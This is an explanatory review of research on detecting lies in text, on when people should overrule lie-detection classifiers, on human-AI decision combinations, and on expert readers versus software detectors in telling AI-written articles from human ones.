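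The direction of a cue can also depend on who is lying. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes a British study in which 320 people each wrote one true and one false statement. White British and other White European participants used fewer first-person pronouns when they lied, while Black African and South Asian participants used more. Papantoniou and colleagues also ran their own tests on eleven datasets in five languages. They found some cues that held across topics within a language, mainly pronouns and emotional words, but concluded that no single approach works across languages and cultures.

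Loconte and colleagues say that text-based lie detectors are 60% to 90% accurate and transfer poorly to new domains. They also cite a study that used a single cue, the proportion of distinct names of people, places and the like, as a proxy for checkable details. This cue had an AUC of 0.67 on positive hotel reviews and 0.65 on negative ones. The figure of nearly 90% is thus a good estimate of how well word counts separate these two sets of reviews, but probably overstates how well they detect lies.

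### Professional lie-catchers

The standard summary of human lie detection is a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) reports that laypeople were right about 54% of the time and that police officers and judges do no better. People were less accurate when they could only watch a speaker than when they could only listen. The small margin over chance may depend on being from the same culture as the speaker. In three studies that Papantoniou and colleagues list, accuracy was between 54% and 59% when the person judging and the speaker shared a culture, and between 49% and 51% when they didn't.

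Two common explanations for poor lie detection are that people rely on the wrong cues and that the cues are too weak to help anyone. In the lens model, wrong cues would mean a low G (the judge's linear knowledge), and weak cues would mean a low R_e (the predictability of the task).

People all over the world say that liars look away, but gaze has almost no relation to lying (d = 0.03). In a 2011 meta-analysis based on the lens model, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared false beliefs like this one with weak cues as explanations for why people detect lies poorly, and attributed the failure mostly to weak cues. The cues people say they look for seem to be a poor guide to the ones they use. Stated beliefs may still matter somewhat, since *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) links beliefs about verbal cues to success at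 recognising truths, though not lies.

Behavioural cues to lying are very weak. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 88 such cues with a median effect of d = 0.10. If a cue follows a bell curve of the same width for liars and truth-tellers, and half the statements are lies, the best cutoff sorts Φ(d/2) of them correctly, where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below z. For d = 0.10 that is 52%. Twenty independent cues of this strength, weighted perfectly, would have a combined d of 0.10 × √20 = 0.45 and sort 59% correctly.

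In a 2014 meta-analysis, however, Hartwig and Bond found that combinations of cues could identify lies with an average accuracy of 67%. If weak cues were the only problem, people's accuracy would be closer to 67% than to the 54% they achieve, so they must also be using the cues poorly.

### Trained judges and holiday stories

Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) directly compared trained judges with classifiers in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*. They used transcripts of 62 interviews in Italian, 32 about a real holiday and 30 about an invented one. Each speaker first talked freely for about two minutes and then answered unexpected questions, such as whether some event had forced a change of plan.

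A group of 120 lay readers rated the transcripts' credibility by intuition. Another 36 readers, who served as the study's experts, first watched a video lesson on reality monitoring. This method assumes that real memories contain more sights, sounds, places, times and feelings than invented ones, which contain more traces of the speaker's thinking. The experts scored each transcript on eight such criteria and based their verdicts on the total.

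The lay readers were right 54.1% of the time (54.7% in the abstract) and the experts 59.4%. Calling every story true would have been right 51.6% of the time. Neither group did significantly better than that, nor did the experts do significantly better than the lay readers. But each expert read only five or six transcripts, so a real five-point advantage for the experts could easily have gone undetected. The study also defined "expert" loosely. Nineteen of the 36 were psychology students, and only about five were working in forensic psychology at the time.

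To find out why, the researchers fitted classifiers to the experts' scores on the eight criteria. A weighted sum had made the pathologists' ratings of Hodgkin's slides useful for prediction, but weighting did not do the same for these scores. The best classifier fitted to the experts' scores reached 57.9%, and one fitted to an automated version of the criteria reached 57.1%. The criteria apparently did little to distinguish the true stories from the false ones, although 62 cases are also very few for learning good weights.

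Adding measures of length and complexity, such as the number of words and the reading level, raised the best accuracy to 69.4%. Selecting the 20 most informative of 128 language features raised it to 77.3%. Both results were significantly better than the experts' 59.4%.

The 77.3% figure may be inflated. It is the best of twelve results, from four algorithms applied to three portions of the interview, and another algorithm scored only 53.5% with the same method on the same full transcripts. The researchers also seem to have picked the 20 features using all 62 transcripts, including those later used to test the classifiers. With so many features and so few transcripts, some features will match the labels by chance, and cross-validating afterwards doesn't correct for that.

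The 69.4% figure doesn't have this second problem, because the features were chosen in advance on the basis of theory. It came from the free-speech portion alone, and the best result on the full transcripts was 67.2%. The classifier's advantage over the experts was about eight percentage points, or five stories out of 62, much smaller than the gap in the hotel study.

Loconte and colleagues also list the best accuracies of eleven earlier text classifiers. They range from 65% on stories by volunteers to 98% on messages from an online game of Mafia, with 94% for a neural network on Ott's hotel reviews. The range is so wide that the choice of texts probably matters at least as much as the choice of method. By contrast, Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that AI personas, using language models not fitted to labelled lies, correctly judged 85.8% of lies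 but only 19.5% of truths. That is a balanced accuracy of 52.7%.

### Relying on one good cue

Lie-detection training usually gives people more cues to look for. Verschuere and colleagues mention a method with 52 cues that takes three weeks to learn, and a US$900 million programme that taught airport security staff to look for 92. Such training has had limited success, so the researchers told people to judge how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else.

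Detail is probably the best-supported cue to lying. Lob and colleagues know of no other cue that has held up in independent preregistered replications, which are repeat studies whose researchers fixed the analysis in advance. In studies of alibis, its effect size is about d = 0.94. By the formula above, someone who read that cue perfectly and used no other would be right 68% of the time.

The first experiments used students' accounts of what they had done on campus in the past 15 minutes. Half of the students had just acted out stealing an exam and were pretending to have had an ordinary day. When readers could use any cue, they rated lies and truths almost the same (d = 0.06 in the two larger experiments, with 338 participants in total). Readers who rated only the amount of detail, and had not been told that some accounts were lies, gave the true accounts much higher ratings (d = 1.11).

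The researchers turned these ratings into verdicts by averaging them for each statement, choosing a cutoff in one experiment and applying it to the other. Detail ratings were 65% to 67% accurate, and unguided ratings were 50% to 52% accurate. Because these results come from a panel's averaged ratings, a single reader would probably do somewhat worse.

Later experiments tested possible explanations and a more realistic setting:

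- Readers who judged only how much a speaker looked away did little better than chance (d = 0.21, against 1.73 for detail). Having a single cue is not enough, then, and it has to be a good one.
- Four interviewers made decisions on the spot, calling a person truthful if the account scored six or more out of ten for detail. They were right about 91% of 23 honest people and 67% of 21 liars.
- Readers who used detail alone were more accurate than readers who used detail and three other cues. The difference was 58.9% to 54.3% in one experiment and 66.4% to 59.1% in another.

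Equal weights, which performed well for Dawes, work when all the cues are reasonably informative. When most cues are weak, a person who takes them all seriously can do worse than one who uses only the strongest. In an invented example, detail has d = 0.94 and three other independent cues have d = 0.10 each. Adding all four with equal weights gives a combined d of (0.94 + 0.30)/√4 = 0.62 and an accuracy of 62%, down from 68% for detail alone. Even the best possible weights would raise the accuracy only to just over 68%, because the extra cues add so little information.

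The advantage of judging only detail over using four cues has only partly replicated. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 participants. Those who judged detail and used a fixed cutoff to turn their score into a verdict were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who used four cues. This difference is in the same direction as the original but less than half as large. Participants who judged detail without a fixed cutoff scored 62.4%, slightly below the four-cue group, so the earlier result for that version did not replicate. The cutoff may explain much of the benefit, because it leaves less room for a truth bias.

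This replication did not include people who judged freely, so it did not test the detail rule's advantage over unguided judgment. That advantage seems better supported. Lob and colleagues, a team that includes Verschuere, found it again in three experiments with 109, 88 and 144 participants. It remained when participants watched the speakers on video instead of reading their words. In two of the experiments, the speakers' behavior was misleading, with honest speakers looking away and liars holding their gaze. People using the detail rule still did better than people judging freely, but the misleading gaze affected them too.

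Researchers had asked for all the lies in the original nine experiments, and a liar with more at stake might add invented details. The rule also works only if honest speakers remember an event and are willing to describe it. Verschuere and colleagues expect other cues to work better for material such as fake news.

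## When people may overrule a lie-detection model

Text classifiers usually detect lies better than people do, but they still make many mistakes. Loconte and colleagues, in their study of rejected AI accusations, note that many experts strongly disapprove of leaving forensic decisions to machines. The usual proposal is to show the classifier's verdict to a person, who makes the final decision and may notice something the classifier can't. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which is not on the network. A program that counts kinds of words would miss this, but a Londoner would probably find it suspicious. The experiments below test whether people correct enough mistakes this way to outweigh the correct verdicts they overturn.

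### Lies about next week

Kleinberg and Verschuere asked people to describe their most significant activity outside work in the next seven days. Some told the truth. Others were given an activity that a truthful participant had described, which they had no plans to do, and pretended it was theirs. The lies and truths therefore covered the same activities and came from the same pool of writers, unlike the hotel reviews.

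This produced 1,640 usable statements. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,313 of them and tested it on the other 327. Its cues were the word categories of LIWC, the program Ott and colleagues had also tried.

Then 586 judges rated 325 of the held-out statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), earning a small bonus for each correct judgment. Some judges started at the midpoint with no help. Others started at the classifier's estimate and could move the slider as far as they liked. The rest also started there but could move the slider by at most ten points. About three people rated each statement under each set of rules, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

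| | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% | 0.52 |
| Judges free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Judges limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% | 0.75 |

Judges who were free to overrule the classifier did no better than judges who never saw its estimate. They mostly moved the slider towards "truthful", as expected from truth bias, and so let through most of the lies the classifier had caught. Judges limited to ten-point adjustments moved it in the same direction but could do less damage. Their adjustments had much the same effect as raising the threshold and hardly changed the AUC.

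### The arithmetic of overriding

In the broken-leg example, the clinician's mistaken overrules cost more correct answers than the good ones gained. In general, a judge who overturns k yes/no verdicts, of which a share q were wrong, gains kq correct answers and loses k(1 − q), a net change of

k(2q − 1)

A judge who overrules the classifier improves accuracy only if the classifier is wrong in more than half of the cases the judge overturns, which is hard to achieve when the classifier is good.

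The same condition can be written in terms of how well the judge distinguishes the classifier's mistakes from its correct verdicts. If the classifier's accuracy is a, and the judge overturns a share w of its wrong verdicts and a share c of its correct ones, then

final accuracy = a + w(1 − a) − ca

A reviewer helps only if w/c is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, w is the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and c is the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns. The table shows what happens in 100 cases when a hypothetical reviewer overturns 30% of wrong verdicts and 10% of correct ones.

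| Classifier's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 6 | 66% |
| 70% | 9 | 7 | 72% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 78% |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 84% |

The reviewer is equally discerning in every row, but helps the two weaker classifiers and harms the two stronger ones. A more accurate classifier leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to correct and more correct verdicts to wrongly overturn. This reviewer breaks even with a classifier that is 75% accurate.

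Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges were much less discerning. Those who were free to overrule the classifier reversed 165 of its 310 verdicts, 51 rightly and 114 wrongly. That lowered the number of correct answers from 215 to 152, or 49%, slightly below the 51% that the paper gives elsewhere. The judges were about as likely to reverse a correct verdict (53%) as a wrong one (54%).

With the ten-point limit, judges reversed only 51 of 321 verdicts, 23 rightly and 28 wrongly. The apparent improvement in their success rate, to 45%, probably comes from the limit itself. A ten-point change can reverse a verdict only when the classifier's estimate is close to the threshold, where the classifier is often wrong. It was wrong on 44% of the 101 statements to which it gave a probability between 45% and 55%.

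### Confident accusations

The judges in that experiment had little basis for deciding how far to trust the classifier, because their instructions described it only as an AI program trained on some statements. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people more information. Each participant read ten accounts of surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them deceptive, and saw a verdict on each from a model said to be either 54% or 89% accurate. Each verdict came with one of five confidence levels, from indecisive to very confident. The model was fictitious, and the researchers generated its verdicts from the true labels so that the proportion correct matched the stated accuracy.

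People followed the more accurate model more closely, and they accepted "truthful" verdicts from both models much more readily than "deceptive" ones. When the more accurate model called an account deceptive, people moved the rating an average of 17.0 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, compared with 21.8 points for the less accurate model. When the verdict was "truthful", they moved the rating towards "deceptive" by 2.7 points for the more accurate model and 7.8 for the less accurate one.

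People departed further from a model's verdict when the model was confident, especially when it was confident that someone was lying. The researchers had predicted, though, that people would stay closest to the better model when it was confident. The 89% model had an AUC of 0.90 on its own and 0.76 after people gave their own ratings. The 54% model's AUC did not improve significantly, going from 0.54 to 0.57.

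Loconte and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- **Overrated skill.** People who thought they were better than the model departed further from its ratings (a correlation of 0.34). Even participants with the 89% model rated themselves slightly above it on average.
- **Truth default.** A high confidence score with no supporting evidence may not be enough to overcome people's assumption of honesty.
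- **The social cost of accusing.** Calling an honest person a liar does harm, so people may prefer a cautious rating.

The evidence for the first explanation is limited, since the main results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for people's opinions of their own ability. The experiment also did not directly test the social consequences of accusing someone. Participants received no bonus for accuracy, and the researchers did not tell them what would happen to anyone they accused.

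Part of the effect of confidence may be arithmetic. Suppose someone always gives the average of their own rating and the model's, on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful), and their own rating is +10. If the model's rating is −5, the average is 2.5, which is 7.5 points from the model's rating. If the model's rating is −45, the average is −17.5, which is 27.5 points away. This person gives the model's rating the same weight both times but seems to reject it more strongly when the model is more confident that the statement is deceptive.

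The confidence levels were also assigned at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be correct than an indecisive one. A real classifier's confidence usually carries some information, so ignoring it would be a worse mistake than it was here. The fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.76 is therefore stronger evidence than the growing departures that people made the verdicts worse. AUC depends only on how the accounts are ranked, so toning down every rating by the same proportion would not have lowered it.

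### People who ask for the verdict

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had writers describe one real and one invented plan for the coming weekend. Each of 2,040 judges read one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies, and earned 50p for a correct decision. Writers could lose a bonus if a judge called their statement a lie. The classifier, built on Google's BERT language model, was 66.9% accurate.

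| | Accuracy | Statements called lies |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier available | 46.5% | 19.2% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| Verdict available for 5p | 50.8% | 31.8% |
| Classifier alone | 66.9% | 63.9% |

Seeing the verdict made people about ten percentage points more accurate, but they were still about ten points less accurate than the classifier. The reported percentages imply that the 510 judges who were automatically shown a verdict overturned it in 219 cases, 83 rightly and 136 wrongly. Their success rate was 38%, not far above the 33% expected if they had chosen verdicts to overturn at random.

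When the classifier's verdict cost 5p, only 31% of judges asked for it, but those who did usually followed it. They accepted 84.9% of "lie" verdicts, compared with 40.2% among judges who saw the verdict without asking. The gap was smaller for "truth" verdicts, which the two groups accepted 94.4% and 87.0% of the time.

Von Schenk and colleagues tested whether the people who asked for the verdict were already more inclined to accuse. They let another group request it, then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked called 28.1% of statements lies, compared with 20.8% among those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people who ask are not inherently more accusatory, although the result doesn't rule out a modest difference.

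They also suspect that people who would not have asked for a verdict ignore it when they get one. If 30% of judges accused at the 60% rate seen among people who bought the verdict, and the other 70% accused at the usual 20% rate, the overall rate would be 32%, close to the 30.4% observed among judges who saw the verdict automatically.

Judges were more likely to consult the classifier if they believed it was better than they were, or better than the average person. How guilty they said they would feel about a false accusation made no measurable difference. That is some evidence against the idea that people consult a classifier mainly to shift blame, but von Schenk and colleagues still think blame-shifting may help explain why those who consult it are so willing to accuse.

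### Algorithm aversion

People also reject better predictions when nobody is being accused. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants application data for past MBA students and asked them to predict how well each student had done. Participants could choose whether their bonus depended on their own predictions or a statistical model's. The model's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions.

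Participants who first saw 15 of the model's predictions, and how far off each one was, were less likely to choose it than participants who had not. Across five studies, which included a different prediction task, 741 people saw the model and a human make predictions for the same cases. The model outperformed the human for 83% of these people, yet the 741 as a group were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of them.

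This can't fully explain the lie-detection results. Von Schenk's judges each read a single statement, so they had no chance to see the classifier fail. Their reluctance must have had another cause, such as prior beliefs about algorithms or an unwillingness to accuse someone of lying.

People are more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its predictions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict school students' percentile scores in a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions. Both of these groups also made more accurate predictions on average than the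 group that could use the model only without changes.

The gain came from people using a model they would otherwise have rejected, so it doesn't show that their adjustments improved its predictions. In a later experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust it only slightly as when they could adjust it more. Limited adjustment also led to better long-term performance than unlimited adjustment. Kleinberg and Verschuere's results fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed at 67% when adjustments were limited to ten points but fell to 51% when they were unlimited. If an institution must give people some control over a classifier that outperforms them, a tight limit is probably safer.

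### When people and models do better together

Lie detection is an unfavourable case for combining people and models because people are so much less accurate than the models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, a close relative of Cohen's d. A positive g means the combination did better.

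| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

A study that compares assisted people only with unassisted people can report a large benefit even when the AI would have done better alone. Von Schenk's experiment would look like a success in that comparison.

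Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate why relative skill matters with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they reached 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and together they reached 90%. For every 100 bird pictures, people must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

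The results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how any particular combination will do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference overall. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.87, was too wide to say whether the approach works.

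One option is to have people decide only the cases on which the classifier is unsure. Sending them n cases changes the number of correct answers by n times the difference between people's accuracy and the classifier's on those cases. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's data, the classifier was right on 56% of the 101 statements with probabilities between 45% and 55%, and unaided judges were right on 47%, so handing these statements over would have produced about nine fewer correct answers. On the 27 most uncertain statements, judges who were free to overrule the classifier were right 60% of the time and the classifier 50%, but a difference of about three statements could easily be chance.

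Judges with a better method might still make this design work, because a person needs only modest skill to beat a classifier that is nearly guessing. Judging statements only by how detailed they were gave 65% to 67% accuracy on students' alibis. At 65%, this method would have added about nine correct answers on those 101 statements, raising accuracy over the whole test by nearly three percentage points. But that accuracy may not carry over to lies about future plans. Kleinberg and Verschuere did not tell their judges about detail because research had not settled which cues reveal such lies.

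Another option is to collect a person's judgment before they see the classifier's output, and let a formula combine the two. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, say that gains from this kind of statistical combination are well documented. The formula can weight each source by its past accuracy, which would give very little weight to Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges, who had an AUC of 0.52.

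Berger and colleagues propose giving people a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. They reexamined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better results when participants also received this feedback (g = 0.30) and with worse results when they didn't (g = −0.31). Without feedback, people have no good way to tell whether a convincing explanation accompanies a correct verdict.

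The evidence that feedback helps is tentative. The positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes, and its credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Dietvorst's participants also became less willing to use a model after feedback exposed its errors, though they had to accept or reject it for a series of predictions. Someone who decides case by case can learn where the model tends to fail and distrust it only there. Such feedback is hard to provide in real investigations, because investigators often never find out who was lying.

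## Five experienced readers against AI-text detectors

In the lie-detection experiments, people rarely improved on a good classifier's predictions and often made them worse. Russell and colleagues found people who could match the best software at a different task, telling whether a person or a language model had written an article. The majority vote of five of these readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

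Half of the articles were human-written nonfiction, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers produced the other half by giving a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length of each human article and having it write its own version, so that readers could not use topic or length to tell them apart. Readers saw the articles in random order, without titles, and did not know that they came in pairs. They gave a verdict on each, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation, and never learned which verdicts were right.

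The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. GPT-4o also wrote those in the third, then reworded them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, released during the study, wrote those in the last two batches. For the fifth, it had instructions to make them pass as human.

Nine people read the first batch. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. They were close to guessing, as were the 1,054 participants who judged news texts in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026). The other five, who wrote or edited with language models weekly or daily, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, with average ratings of 4.03 and 4.39, so confidence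 was a poor guide to accuracy.

### One vote against single detectors

Only the five strong readers went on to the other four batches. The table shows everyone's mistakes over all 300 articles, calculated from the study's rates for each batch.

| | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles flagged (of 150) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five readers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pangram, version trained on disguised text | 1 | 4 | 5 |
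| Pangram, standard version | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Reader 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Reader 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Reader 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| GPTZero | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Reader 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| Binoculars | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Reader 3 | 61 | 3 | 64 |
| RADAR | 127 | 3 | 130 |

Both versions of Pangram beat every individual reader. The average reader caught 86.9% of the AI articles, flagged 5.6% of the human ones and made 28 errors, about as many as GPTZero. If one article in ten were AI-written, 63% of the average reader's flags would be right, compared with 84% for the standard version of Pangram.

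The vote did better than Pangram by only four or five articles, which could easily be chance. It produced no false positives on 150 human articles, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, about the same as Pangram's.

Voting helped because the readers seldom made the same mistake. If their errors were independent, we would expect about 1.3 wrong majorities in 300 articles, given the individual error rates in each batch, and there was one. The majority misjudged an o1-pro article about the search for a ninth planet. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few of their usual signs of AI writing in it and judged it human-written.

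A majority vote of five readers can still work when one is completely fooled, as Reader 3 was in the last batch, but it is less reliable when two are. If Reader 2 had also missed every AI article in that batch, Readers 1, 4 and 5 would all have had to flag an article for the vote to catch it. At their individual rates, the vote would have caught about 84% of the AI articles.

The panel was slow and expensive. Each reading cost $2.82 on average, so a five-reader vote cost about $14 per article. The readers had a week for each batch.

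### Reworded and disguised articles

The totals hide large differences between batches. The next table gives the share of AI articles that each method caught.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Average reader | 92.7% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Average without Reader 3 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
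| Pangram, standard version | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| RADAR | 66.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewording made no difference to the readers, Pangram or GPTZero, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed about four in ten of the reworded articles. Those two rely on word probabilities, which rewording probably changes more than it changes the features people notice. Disguise lowered the standard Pangram's sensitivity from 100% to 90% and reduced that of GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars much more. The readers' vote still caught every disguised article. RADAR did badly even before the articles were reworded or disguised, although its developers had trained it against a paraphrasing program.

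A majority vote among the three detectors would have caught fewer AI articles than Pangram alone. Of the 30 AI articles in the disguised batch, Pangram caught 27, GPTZero 14 and Binoculars 2. Any majority must include GPTZero or Binoculars, so a vote could have caught at most 16. Voting helps when most of the detectors are accurate and they make mistakes on different articles.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weaker detectors, though. Binoculars flagged 1.3% of the human articles, while the average reader flagged 5.6%, so Binoculars could have caught more AI articles with a looser threshold. Russell and colleagues used the thresholds that its developers recommend. For Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, they set a 5% false-positive rate on 40 held-out human articles, so the threshold depended on two articles. The individual readers still did worse than Pangram, which on average caught more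 AI articles than they did, with fewer false alarms.

### Useful and misleading cues

The strong readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and quotations in 22.3%. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", lists of exactly three items, quotations in which every speaker sounds like the rest of the article, and vague, cheerful conclusions.

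The weak readers noticed some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They took any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the strong readers knew which words to look for. The weak readers also expected people to write more grammatically than language models, when human writers make more errors. They attributed a neutral tone to AI as well, which is a serious mistake with newspaper articles.

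The strong readers also made mistakes because of vocabulary. When they mistook a human article for AI text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve".

These percentages are based on the reasons readers wrote down, which may not be what swayed them, just as the cues people say they use to spot lies may not be the ones they rely on. The researchers labelled 25 explanations by hand, used them to refine GPT-4o's instructions, and then had it sort the 1,500 into categories.

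Each reader had favourite cues, which probably explains why their errors overlapped so little:

- Reader 1 noticed names. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles in the first two batches mentioned an Emily or a Sarah, and no other reader picked up on it. The cue was less use against o1-pro, which prefers the names of real people.
- Reader 2 relied heavily on overused words and had never used Claude. On the Claude batch this reader's sensitivity fell to 80% and the false-positive rate rose to 30%. Three others who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7%.
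- Reader 3 treated contractions, slang and words like "just" as signs of a human author. That did no harm until o1-pro began to write informally. This reader caught five of its 30 articles in the fourth batch and none in the fifth, and cited formality in 83.3% of the explanations for the fifth, having never mentioned it in the second and third.
- Reader 4 judged whether the details were specific and had a reason to be there, and Reader 5 whether quotations sounded natural. Both caught at least 93.3% of the AI articles in each o1-pro batch.

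Subtler cues may therefore remain more useful than word lists after a change of model, but two readers are weak evidence for that. Reader 3's collapse is stronger evidence that a useful cue can become misleading, because the cue worked on three batches and then misled this reader on the next. Reader 3 could not have known, because the panel received no feedback.

### Giving the experts' cues to a language model

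Before the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they used, and edited the lists into a guide. They then prompted GPT-4o and o1 to classify all 300 articles with and without the guide. In some runs the model returned only a label, and in others it also had to explain the label. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then the false-positive rate.

| | Without the guide | With the guide |
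|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, label only | 71.3%, 6.7% | 76.0%, 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, label and explanation | 42.0%, 2.0% | 78.0%, 10.0% |
| o1, label only | 63.3%, 5.3% | 46.7%, 0% |
| o1, label and explanation | 54.0%, 4.0% | 45.3%, 0% |

These are averages of the five batches, because several of the study's overall figures don't match its columns. For example, it lists 42.2% for o1 with the label only, and so identifies the wrong setting as o1's best.

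The guide made GPT-4o more likely to flag an article and o1 less likely. For GPT-4o with explanations, the guide raised balanced accuracy from 70% to 84%, only slightly above the 82% it reached with neither guide nor explanation. The guide lowered o1's balanced accuracy. Neither model came near the average reader's 91%.

Given the guide, GPT-4o caught one in 30 of the disguised articles and o1 caught none. The test put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers had produced those articles to get past someone using the guide. But the readers whose knowledge went into the guide still caught 74% on average. Either the readers knew more than they had written down, or the models could not apply what they wrote.

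Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, later used some of the readers' explanations to train a detector that points to its evidence. They first trained a language model to imitate about 2,300 annotated examples. This model had an AUC of 0.638 and detected no AI-generated texts at a 1% false-positive rate. They then trained it on texts of known authorship using reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Its AUC rose to 0.927, and it detected 63.8% of AI-generated texts at the same false-positive rate.

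Nearly all of the accuracy came from practice on texts with ground-truth labels. The formulas were also fitted using ground-truth labels, which the clinicians lacked. The experts' explanations may still be useful for training, since other language models had written most of the annotations and the first stage was only meant to teach the format.

### How the five readers were chosen

The study's title says that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate detectors, which is a broader claim than the selection of the panel supports. The researchers found one strong reader among the first five people they tested, then recruited ten candidates with a similar background and screened them.

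The candidates started with five articles that at most two of the original five readers had judged correctly. Those who got at least four right went on to the rest of the first batch, and joined the panel if they scored at least 54 out of 60. Five candidates passed the first test, and four of those passed the second. Someone who is right 70% of the time on such articles would fail the first test almost half the time, so the rejected candidates may not have been poor at detecting AI text. But an editor who hires a frequent ChatGPT user without testing them has no grounds to expect results as good as the panel's.

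The panel's 92.7% on the first batch is partly due to this selection, since four of the five had to do well on those same articles to be included. On the other 240 articles, which weren't used to select them, the average reader caught 85.5% of the AI articles and flagged 6.2% of the human ones, and the vote still made only one error. Selection therefore slightly exaggerates the first result but doesn't explain the later ones. These five readers were good at the task, but it's uncertain how many other people are.

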